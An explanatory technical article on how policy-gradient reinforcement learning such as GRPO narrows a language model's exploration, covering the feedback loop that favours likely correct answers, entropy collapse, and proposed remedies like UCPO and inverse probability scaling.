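# Why policy-gradient training makes language models explore less

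## How policy-gradient training works, and the argument in brief

Policy-gradient training is a kind of reinforcement learning. A training program samples outputs from a model, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates its first large-scale use on language models to InstructGPT in 2022, which OpenAI trained to give answers that people prefer. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used reinforcement learning to substantially improve the mathematical reasoning of its R1 model.

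Many researchers who work with policy-gradient training argue that, as a side effect, it makes language models explore less. They reason that training can reinforce only the answers a model produces, so common correct answers get most of the reinforcement. Rare correct answers become less likely, until the model hardly produces them.

### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. No probability reaches zero, however low the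 logit. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

The model draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy. Yang and colleagues point out that all the randomness in this process comes from the policy, because appending a token to a text involves no chance.

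Exploration means sampling responses to which the policy currently gives a low probability. Standard training has no separate mechanism for this, so unusual responses appear only when random sampling happens to produce them. Developers can flatten the distribution by raising the temperature, a number that divides the logits. At temperature 2, the three probabilities above become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. But *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that a high temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) contrast ordinary sampling with "deliberate exploration", where the training objective includes a bonus for novel responses.

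Language models start reinforcement learning with less randomness than many other learning systems. A program that learns a game this way often starts from random play. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that pretraining has already concentrated a language model's distribution sharply around certain solutions before reinforcement learning begins.

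### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the response they prefer from each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments, and its score serves as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs its code against tests, and usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

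Most of the argument concerns RLVR, because its pass-or-fail check gives every correct response the same reward. A reward model gives graded scores, so two good responses seldom tie exactly, and the tastes of the people who supplied the comparisons can favour one of them. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a graph-colouring puzzle with six valid colourings, all of which the checking program accepts and rewards equally. If a model trained on such puzzles ends up giving one colouring nearly every time, the cause must be the training process or the model's initial probabilities, since the reward doesn't favour any of the six.

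### One step of GRPO

The most common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a variant of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that needs fewer computing resources. Both methods need a baseline, an estimate of the model's usual score on a problem, to tell whether a response did better or worse than usual. PPO trains a separate network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt. One GRPO step works as follows.

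1. The training program samples a group of responses, called rollouts, from the current policy. Shao and colleagues drew 64 per question; groups of 8 to 32 are also common.
2. The checking program scores each rollout.
3. The training program computes an advantage for each rollout: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It changes the network's parameters so as to raise the log-probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower it in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule stops rewarding the change once a token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time, typically by about 20 percent.
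5. It discards the rollouts and samples new ones from the updated policy. Drawing the training data from the model under training in this way is on-policy sampling.

Take a group of eight with two correct responses. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages add up to 3.46, as do the six negative ones with the sign reversed. (The calculation divides the variance by the group size, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. Code that divides by seven gets +1.62 and −0.54, which changes nothing of substance.)

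Both correct responses receive +1.73 whether they are near copies or unrelated solutions, because the formula has no term for variety. The formula does reward success more on hard problems, where a single correct response among the eight gets +2.65. A rare correct answer can therefore be strongly reinforced, but only if the model samples it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when all eight responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong". In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a first training run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The model could not yet succeed at the task, so the algorithm had nothing to reinforce. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) describes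 the same loss of signal on easy problems, where almost every rollout succeeds.

### Entropy, the KL penalty and pass@k

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each option. If a model uses four solution methods with probability 0.25 each, the entropy with natural logarithms is 1.39. If it uses one method with probability 0.97 and the other three with 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Entropy is zero when one option is certain. Researchers usually compute it over the next token and average it along the response. In the RLVR literature, "entropy collapse" means a premature fall in entropy. But entropy doesn't measure correctness, so it also falls when a model stops making mistakes, which is the purpose of training.

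The KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. It is based on the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the policy's probability for an option and q is the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy now gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37. The training program multiplies this by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the objective. With the coefficient of 0.04 that Shao and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.015. Some developers set the coefficient to zero.

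Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.05, this gives 0.05 with one attempt, 0.34 with eight and 0.96 with 64. When k is large, pass@k shows which problems a model can solve at all, and researchers call the share of such problems the model's coverage.

Training can raise a model's accuracy while lowering its coverage, as an invented example shows. Before training, a model solves problem A with probability 0.30 and problem B with probability 0.05. After training, it solves A with probability 0.90 and never solves B. Its average accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 0.175 to 0.45, but its average pass@64 has fallen from 0.98 to 0.50. Researchers dispute whether real training has this effect. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in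 LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the best-known evidence that it does.

### The argument as a chain of claims

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) sets out nearly all of the argument. The argument consists of five claims, some better established than others.

1. The reward does not tell correct answers apart. This is mathematics. A policy that always gives the same correct answer and a policy that spreads its probability evenly over all correct answers both earn the maximum expected reward, so the objective offers no reason to prefer either.

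2. Likely correct answers appear more often among the rollouts. This too is mathematics: in a group of K rollouts, an answer with probability π appears K × π times on average. In a group of 16, a correct answer with probability 0.30 appears 4.8 times on average. One with probability 0.02 appears 0.32 times, and is missing altogether from 72 percent of groups.

3. Answers that appear more often receive more reinforcement. Every correct rollout in a group carries the same advantage, so the total push behind an answer is that advantage times the number of its appearances. As a sum this is plain arithmetic. How far the push moves the answer's probability depends on the network.

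4. The likely correct answer pulls ahead of the rare one. Here the mathematics covers simplified models only. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for a softmax policy with one adjustable logit per answer and smooth, noise-free updates. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) has a similar result for a mixture of fixed policies: among those that earn the same top reward, the ratio of the likelier to the less likely strictly increases. A real network has no separate logit for each answer. Its answers share billions of parameters, and an update for one can raise or lower another, so only experiments can show whether the same thing happens there. The theorems also concern ratios. A rare correct answer can lose ground to a common one and still become more likely than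 it was, as long as both are taking probability from wrong answers.

5. A correct answer that has dropped out of the rollouts cannot recover. Lochab and colleagues place the threshold at a probability well below 1/K, where an answer goes unsampled in most groups and loses probability whenever the others gain. The low chance of sampling it is mathematics. "Cannot recover" is too strong, because softmax probabilities never reach zero, and the same paper elsewhere says only that recovery becomes unlikely. Consider a correct answer with probability 0.001 and a run that visits each prompt eight times with 16 rollouts, the schedule that d'Aliberti and colleagues used. If the probability stayed where it was, the run would sample that answer at least once with a chance of 12 percent. Bigger groups help slowly: *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) observes that correct responses in the long tail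 remain unlikely to appear even with many rollouts. What remains empirical is whether learning on other answers and other prompts brings the lost answer back, or buries it further.

Researchers who agree that training favours likely answers disagree about why. Sinha and colleagues think it follows from the objective itself, which is to maximise expected reward. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found that GRPO rarely raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs in their training data, but they hold that the GRPO objective does not favour likely answers. If anything, they argue, it should favour rare ones, since doubling a tiny probability takes very little probability from anything else. They suspect that the bias comes from the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. If Sinha and colleagues are right, the objective has to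 change, whereas different settings might be enough to correct a bias in the optimizer.

In short, training favours safe answers, meaning answers that are likely and reliably rewarded. Verma uses the word in this sense when he lists a model that collapses into "repeating one safe answer" among the common failures of reinforcement learning. Even a dangerous answer is safe in this sense if the policy often produces it and the reward function always accepts it. A common wrong answer is not safe, because it gets a negative advantage every time it appears next to a correct one, and so is penalised more often than a rare one.

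### Why lost exploration matters

Training itself depends on varied responses. GRPO learns from differences between the rollouts in a group, so it learns nothing when a policy gives the same response sixteen times. If the policy's favoured approach fails on a problem, the policy needs to give some probability to another approach. Otherwise every rollout fails and, as Tuyls and colleagues put it, common algorithms "will not make any progress".

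Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report that accuracy rose for a time and then dropped abruptly in their runs, which covered two model families and five training recipes. They attribute the drop to a loss of distinct reasoning strategies, and offer a proof that non-trivial accuracy requires a minimum number of them. This explanation is less certain than the observed drop, because it depends on the assumptions of their theory and because long reinforcement-learning runs can break down for other reasons too.

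Losing variety also hurts some users. Someone who wants the answer to a sum needs only one correct response, but a person choosing among plans, designs or programs benefits from real alternatives, and so does any system that samples many candidates and picks the best. Variety also helps when circumstances change. Lochab and colleagues prove that if a change rules out some of the correct answers, and no one knows in advance which, spreading probability evenly over all of them keeps the most probability on valid answers in the worst case.

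Current models can be very narrow by this standard. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for eight colourings of each of 128 graphs. All 1,024 responses were correct, but the eight responses to a graph contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. On programming problems with several hundred valid outputs, even 512 attempts per problem produced only one to four of them. Outsiders cannot examine earlier versions of the model, so they cannot tell from these results which stage of training made it so narrow. To find out, they would have to track the probabilities of individual answers from one update to the next.

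## Why likely correct answers pull ahead of rare ones

Researchers can simplify the problem by replacing the language model with a table that holds one logit for each complete answer. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, as it does for tokens. The answers share no parameters, so researchers can work out by hand exactly what each update does to each answer.

### A reward that is indifferent within the correct set

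If every correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every wrong answer earns 0, the expected reward on a prompt equals Z, the total probability of the correct answers. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, and a policy gives one a probability of 0.30 and the other 0.03. Its expected reward is 0.33. The expected reward would be the same if the policy gave each answer 0.165, or gave one answer 0.33 and the other 0.

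Lochab and colleagues describe a policy by two quantities: Z, the total probability it gives to correct answers, and q(y) = π(y)/Z, each correct answer's share of that total. Expected reward depends only on Z. When Z reaches 1, the gradient of the expected reward is zero whatever the shares are, so nothing in the reward makes a policy that favours one correct answer spread probability to the others.

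The updates must be what makes the split of probability among correct answers more lopsided. The reward doesn't favor any particular split, so it can't explain why the split changes instead of staying as it was.

### From sample counts to a widening gap

In a group of K rollouts, a correct answer y with probability π(y) appears Kπ(y) times on average. Each appearance gets the same advantage A, so the expected update that raises the answer's log-probability is weighted by A × Kπ(y).

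*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) derives how a single update changes the logits. When the policy samples an answer with probability P and positive advantage A, the update raises that answer's logit by η(1 − P)A, where η is the learning rate. It lowers every other answer's logit by ηA times that answer's own probability. Each time it is sampled, a rare answer with probability 0.03 therefore gains 0.97ηA, while a more common one with probability 0.30 gains 0.70ηA. The rare answer is at a disadvantage only because it is sampled less often.

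GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group, so the deductions from other answers cancel out. An answer that appears N times ends up with a logit change of ηNA, which averages ηAKπ(y) if A is held fixed. The logarithm of the ratio between two softmax probabilities is simply the difference between their logits. For two correct answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂, Lochab and colleagues arrive at

expected change in log(π₁/π₂) per step = ηAK(π₁ − π₂).

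The change is positive whenever π₁ is larger than π₂, and it grows as the gap grows.

If K = 8 and two correct answers have probabilities 0.30 and 0.03, the common answer appears 2.4 times per group on average and the rare one 0.24 times. The common answer appears at least once in 94 percent of groups, and the rare one in 22 percent. If ηA is 0.01, the log-ratio of their probabilities rises by 0.01 × 8 × 0.27 = 0.022 per step. At that rate, the ratio would double from 10 to 20 in about 32 steps, but it actually doubles sooner because the gap keeps widening. Once the rare answer's probability has fallen to 0.003, it appears in about one group in 42.

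An answer's chance of appearing in a group declines gradually as its probability falls, so the sampling threshold near 1/K is not sharp. With K = 8, an answer with probability 1/8 appears in 66 percent of groups, and one with probability 1/80 appears in 10 percent.

A shrinks as more responses in a group are correct, although the formula treats it as a constant. In a group of eight, each correct response gets +1.73 if two are correct, +0.38 if seven are, and 0 if all eight are. The loop weakens as the policy gets better at a problem and stops in groups where every response is correct. So the gap widens fastest while the policy still gets the problem wrong fairly often.

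An answer missing from a group can gain or lose probability, depending on what the group contains. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probabilities of all unsampled answers move in the same direction. They are certain to fall once every sampled correct answer is more likely than every sampled wrong one, but they can rise before then. This contradicts the claim by Lochab and colleagues that a missing answer always loses probability because the sampled answers gain at its expense.

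For example, a policy gives a common wrong answer probability 0.60, a common correct answer 0.30 and a rare correct answer 0.03. A group of eight samples contains the wrong answer five times and the common correct answer three times. With η = 0.01, the update raises the unsampled rare answer from 0.0300 to 0.0303, because the wrong answer loses more probability than the common correct answer gains. If the common correct answer instead has probability 0.60 and appears five times, and the wrong answer has 0.30 and appears three times, the same update lowers the rare answer to 0.0296. A rare correct answer can therefore gain probability early in training and lose it later, but in both cases its probability falls relative to the common correct answer's.

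### A different gradient keeps the ratio constant

The derivation assumes plain gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. Averaged over samples, this changes the logit of answer a by ηπ(a)A(a), and the factor π(a) causes the loop. A natural policy gradient instead measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. Moving the logit of a rare answer hardly alters the distribution, so the natural gradient allows a larger step there. The factor π(a) disappears, and each logit moves by ηA(a). *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019), a paper on agents that play games, presents both rules.

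The probabilities of two correct answers with the same advantage then grow by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. For example, probabilities of 0.30 and 0.03 might become 0.60 and 0.06, which is still a ratio of ten to one. The expected drift is gone, even though the reward, the objective and the policy are the same as before.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that a correct answer's gain in probability is proportional to its starting probability. Likelier correct answers therefore gain more in absolute terms, but proportional gains leave the ratios between correct answers unchanged. Likelier answers pull ahead in this analysis because, by a separate result, they have a better chance of gaining probability at all.

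Under a natural gradient, sampling noise can still make the probabilities of equally good answers diverge. For its average change to be ηA, an answer with probability 0.03 has to move by ηA/0.03 each time it is sampled and not at all otherwise, so its path is jerky. In the model of GRPO that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) present in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, correct answers keep their proportions on average, but the noise of finite batches makes the proportions wander until only a few answers are left. The same process in biology is called genetic drift, in which a gene variant can take over a small population by luck. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) draws the same parallel and reports that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size and grow with the learning rate, so going from 8 rollouts to 32 would halve them.

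Larger groups would not remove the loop that plain gradients create. K appears in the drift formula only because the formula sums over the rollouts. If the training program averages over them instead, the drift is ηA(π₁ − π₂) for a group of any size.

A natural gradient does not protect every algorithm either. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar apply the same analysis to STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. They find that the log-ratio grows at a rate of (π₁ − π₂)/Z, so the likelier answer pulls ahead even without noise.

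Real networks follow neither calculation exactly. Developers compute plain gradients and pass them to an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter rather than each answer. The factor π(y) therefore remains in the signal, which favours the loop over pure chance. But a response consists of many tokens, each with its own softmax, and two answers that begin alike gain probability together up to the token where they differ. They also share parameters. The table shows the likely direction of change but gives little indication of its speed.

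There is some evidence that the factor π(a) matters in neural networks. Hennes and colleagues trained small networks on two kinds of poker and a bidding card game, and reversed the sign of the rewards partway through. The version without the factor came closer to optimal play, and did so faster. Plain policy gradients are slow to raise the probability of an action that has become unlikely, even when it becomes the best one. However, the networks had only two layers of 128 units, and the agents had to adapt to changing rewards, whereas the rewards from the checking program in RLVR don't change in this way.

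### Collapse in small simulations

Lochab and colleagues tested their derivation on a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They ran GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds each. When the correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the one that started most likely ended with the largest share in every run. The same happened when the ratio was 1.5:1.2:1. Accuracy stayed high, but the entropy of the correct outputs' shares ended at 16 percent of its maximum in the 4:2:1 runs and 32 percent in the 1.5:1.2:1 runs.

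Even when all outputs started with equal probabilities, the policy collapsed onto a single output in all five runs. One output won three times and the other two won once each. Chance creates the initial gap, since nine correct rollouts spread over three equally likely answers split exactly 3-3-3 only 8.5 percent of the time. The loop then amplifies whichever answer is ahead. Lochab and colleagues liken this to a Pólya urn, where a person draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The effect they found is stronger, because plain gradients raise the leader's expected share, while each colour's expected share in a classic urn stays the same.

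In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) used a larger table of 300 responses, with two correct solution modes of 20 responses each. The modes started with equal probability and drifted apart, generally further with groups of 8 than with groups of 32. With unlimited samples, they stayed equal. The authors correctly conclude that finite sampling is enough to break the symmetry. But the test can't separate the effect of noise from that of the feedback loop, because the loop has no gap to amplify until noise creates one.

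Their other experiment, which is more telling, consisted of 900 simulations with various starting imbalances, group sizes and small KL penalties. In 832 of them, one mode fell below one expected appearance per group within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6 percent of those modes rose back above that threshold in the next 200 updates. A mode right at the threshold still appears in roughly two-thirds of groups, so missing samples alone can hardly explain so few recoveries. If the movement were pure chance, a mode that had just fallen below the threshold would often cross it again, so the steady fall looks more like the effect of the loop than random drift.

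Sinha and colleagues simulated multi-step answers with an agent that moves through a grid to one of two goals with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths lead to one goal and seven to the other. The agent found both goals early, but GRPO then drove visits to the goal with seven paths to zero, despite an entropy bonus. So the policy can stop producing an answer it has already found, and the number of ways to reach each answer can determine which one it keeps. In a language model, an answer with many possible wordings would have the same advantage.

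### Is the objective or the training process to blame?

Sinha and colleagues argue that the objective itself causes this, because expected reward weights each outcome's reward by its probability, which gives common outcomes a stronger learning signal. For the tabular softmax policy, they prove that the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities, log(p₁/p₂), changes at a rate of p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where a is the advantage. This is the same feedback loop that Lochab and colleagues describe, but with exact averages instead of samples, so plain gradients widen an existing gap even without sampling noise.

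In the paper's abstract, Sinha and colleagues go further. They write that the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward, and that collapse follows whatever the optimization algorithm. But that formula describes a natural gradient and differs from the one in the theorem. Under a natural gradient, the ratio between two equally good answers stays constant because their difference in reward is zero. Natural gradient ascent also maximises expected reward. If the same objective produces concentration with one algorithm and a constant ratio with another, the objective can't be the whole cause.

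Sinha and colleagues also say that entropy bonuses and KL penalties do not affect the result, but this is true only in the sense that adding either one changes the objective. In the equations of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, an entropy bonus adds a term that pulls every ratio back towards one.

Their criticism fits better when rewards are unequal. A policy that mixes an answer worth 1.0 with one worth 0.9 earns less than a policy that always gives the better answer, so maximising expected reward requires always giving the better one. Graded scores from a reward model often create this situation, whereas a pass-or-fail check gives every correct answer the same reward.

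By contrast, Fan and colleagues and Li and colleagues do not think the objective is at fault. Fan and colleagues prove that with unlimited samples and a KL penalty, the best policy never lowers the probability of any correct solution mode. In their view, the damage comes from using small groups of samples, because training reinforces the modes that happen to appear in them. But the proof covers only the optimum, not the path training takes to reach it. Along that path, plain gradient ascent can widen the ratio between the probabilities of likely and rare correct answers, however many samples it uses, and a run may stop long before the KL penalty has reduced that ratio.

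Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar combine the two positions. They find that GRPO treats correct answers neutrally on average, but they still fault the objective because nothing in it rewards variety. The dispute is partly about the word "cause". An objective that required variety could prevent collapse under all of these dynamics, and an update without the factor π(y) would remove the loop under the present objective. For binary rewards, the position of Lochab and colleagues is the most convincing. They argue that the objective does not determine the correct answers' shares of probability, and that sampling with plain gradients shifts those shares toward the answer that is already most likely.

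### Two repairs and what they cost

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method of Lochab and colleagues, maximises log Z − τ × KL(u‖q), where u assigns every correct answer an equal probability and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Only the policy that spreads all its probability evenly over the correct answers maximises this objective.

UCPO redistributes the positive advantage within a group without changing the total. Each correct response keeps a fraction 1 − τ of its usual advantage, and UCPO divides the rest among the correct responses in inverse proportion to their probabilities. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.03, and τ is 0.2. GRPO would give both +1.73, while UCPO gives the more likely response +1.45 and the less likely one +2.01.

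In the simulation with 20 outputs, UCPO kept the shares nearly equal and accuracy close to 100 percent. Lochab and colleagues then trained three language models on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
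| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

Correct responses also differed more from one another. The share of a correct response's formulas that appeared in no other correct response to the same problem rose from 0.182 to 0.215. Training took about as long as with GRPO.

The smallest model lost the most single-attempt accuracy, two points on average and 3.6 on the MATH benchmark. The largest gain, 13 points of pass@64 for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, amounts to four more problems out of 30. On the DeepSeek 7B model, a rival method that adds an entropy-based bonus to the advantage reached 83.1 on average, practically the same as UCPO. When τ, which controls the strength of the penalty, was set to 0.5, the 1.5B model's pass@64 fell below that of GRPO. Lochab and colleagues attribute this to large and noisy weights on improbable responses.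 The weights also depend on the probability of the whole response, so an unusual wording of the common method gets extra weight, as does a truly different method.

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of its outcome, estimated from the outcome's share of the group's rollouts. If one correct outcome makes up 8 of 16 rollouts and another makes up 2, each rollout of the common outcome earns 2 and each rollout of the rare one earns 8. Both outcomes then contribute a total of 16, however often they appear. In expectation, training now pushes the two probabilities together when the outcomes have equal rewards. If the rewards differ, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to them. A lower limit on the estimated probability keeps the scaled rewards from becoming extreme.

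They tested it with Gemma-3 4B, a small language model from Google, on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite list of valid answers. The share of valid answers that the trained model produced rose from 16 to 44 percent on causal graphs, from 32 to 90 percent on three-dimensional block structures, and from 10 to 61 percent on logical expressions. In a separate test with a model that designs molecules, the number of distinct molecules above a reward threshold of 0.80 rose from 5,695 to 7,371. That test used REINVENT, an established method for molecule design, as the baseline instead of GRPO, so the scaling may not explain the whole increase.

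These gains depend heavily on the settings. On causal graphs, groups of four brought the share to only 17.6 percent, barely better than GRPO. Groups of 32 gave 26 to 35 percent, depending on the lower limit. The 44 percent came from the best of the 15 combinations that Sinha and colleagues tried. Small groups give crude estimates of probability, while large groups can give a rare outcome a very large weight.

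Inverse probability scaling also needs a rule for which responses count as the same outcome. HypoSpace provides one. But when a maths problem has a single correct number, all correct responses have the same outcome, so the scaling can't favour a rare method unless someone first sorts the responses by method.

Neither repair can reinforce a response that the policy didn't sample. Li and colleagues raise this objection to diversity rewards that use only on-policy rollouts. A correct answer with probability 0.003 is missing from 98 percent of groups of eight, and in those groups it gets no direct reinforcement under either repair, just as under GRPO.

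## How reinforcement lowers entropy

Entropy covers every answer, including the wrong ones, which the ratio between two correct answers leaves out. A training program can also compute it at each step without knowing which answers are correct, so developers often use it to gauge exploration. In GRPO runs without countermeasures, entropy usually drops steeply soon after training starts.

### The covariance rule

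Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, prove that one small training step changes the entropy of a softmax policy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a)).

Here π(a) is the probability of answer a before the step, and Δz(a) is how much the step changes its logit. The covariance is the average of the product of log π(a) and Δz(a), minus the product of their averages, with each answer weighted by its probability. It is positive when the step raises the logits of likely answers more than those of unlikely ones, and entropy then falls because of the minus sign. The rule applies both to whole answers in a table and to the choice of a single token.

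Three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80. If a training step raises the logit of the most likely answer by 0.5, the probabilities become 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07, and entropy falls to 0.64. If the step instead raises the logit of the rarest answer by 0.5, the probabilities become 0.66, 0.19 and 0.15, and entropy rises to 0.88.

In the first case, the average product is 0.7 × log 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.125, and the product of the averages is −0.802 × 0.35 = −0.281. The covariance is the difference, 0.156, so the rule predicts that entropy will fall by that amount. It actually falls by 0.161. In the second case, the rule predicts a rise of 0.075, and the actual rise is 0.077.

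*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising one answer's logit lowers the entropy H if the answer's probability is above e^(−H), and raises it if the probability is below. In the example, this threshold is 0.45, so reinforcing the answer with probability 0.2 would raise entropy too. A GRPO update also changes the other logits, which shifts the threshold somewhat.

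Reinforcement can therefore push entropy either way. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, distinguish four cases:

| | Reward for a correct response | Penalty for a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Rare token | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Under plain policy gradients, Δz(a) equals ηπ(a)A(a), and the factor π(a) makes likely correct answers pull ahead of rare ones. A natural gradient drops that factor, but entropy can still fall. Suppose the answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1 are correct and the one with 0.2 is wrong. A natural gradient keeps the ratio between the correct answers at seven to one while it removes the wrong one. Entropy falls to 0.38, less than half its starting value, entirely because the wrong answer is removed.

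### Why easy prompts lower entropy most

On an easy prompt, the likely answers are mostly correct. Suppose only the answer with probability 0.7 is correct, and let the advantage be the reward minus its average. A plain gradient step with learning rate η then lowers entropy by about 0.099η. On a hard prompt, where only the answer with probability 0.1 is correct, the same step raises entropy by about 0.032η because it takes probability from a wrong answer that the model favored.

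Cui and colleagues measured this covariance during a GRPO run on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. They treated each response as a single action and grouped the prompts by the model's accuracy. The covariance was largest on the easiest prompts and smaller on the hard ones, where a high probability was a poor predictor of correctness. The average over all prompts was highest at the start, when entropy fell fastest, and stayed positive throughout the run, so entropy kept falling.

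This also suggests why entropy seldom recovers without intervention. Training raises entropy in two ways, by penalizing confident mistakes and by rewarding rare correct answers. As the policy improves, it makes fewer confident mistakes. It also samples rare correct answers less and less often.

### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues tracked entropy and accuracy while training 11 base models on mathematics and programming problems, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73 percent of the drop in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, both figures were above 93 percent.

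Within each run, accuracy R followed entropy H closely along the curve

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the run. With invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, accuracy would be 31 percent at an entropy of 0.5, 47 percent at 0.1 and 50 percent at zero. The last figure, b − a, is the ceiling: once entropy is gone, the curve allows no further gain.

For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to just the first 36 steps and used it to predict the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms, including GRPO, gave the same curve for the same model and data. The curve's constants changed smoothly with model size, so runs on smaller models could be used to make estimates for larger ones.

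The researchers conclude that a policy trades entropy for reward. The curve alone can't establish this, because both quantities change steadily during training and would line up even if neither depended on the other. The researchers also caution that the relationship is not universal, since others had found different entropy patterns with different starting models or with training data that the policy hadn't generated. When they later kept entropy high artificially, they saw no relationship between its level and accuracy. A direct test is to keep entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still rises.

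### Fixed and adaptive entropy bonuses

The traditional way to keep entropy up is to add a bonus, α × H, to the training objective, which rewards the policy for being uncertain. Cui and colleagues tried four values of α. Entropy barely changed at 0.0001 and 0.001, and it exploded at 0.01. It stayed stable at 0.005, but accuracy was no better than with other methods.

Verma had the same problem with a search agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model. Without an entropy bonus, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. A small bonus didn't stop the collapse, and a large one made the model produce incoherent text. He explains that the bonus has a constant strength while the pressure from the reward changes during training, so a bonus that balances it at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400. A bonus also rewards uncertainty everywhere, including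 between tokens that make no sense.

Computing the entropy bonus exactly also requires keeping the logits of the whole vocabulary in memory for every position, as Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*.

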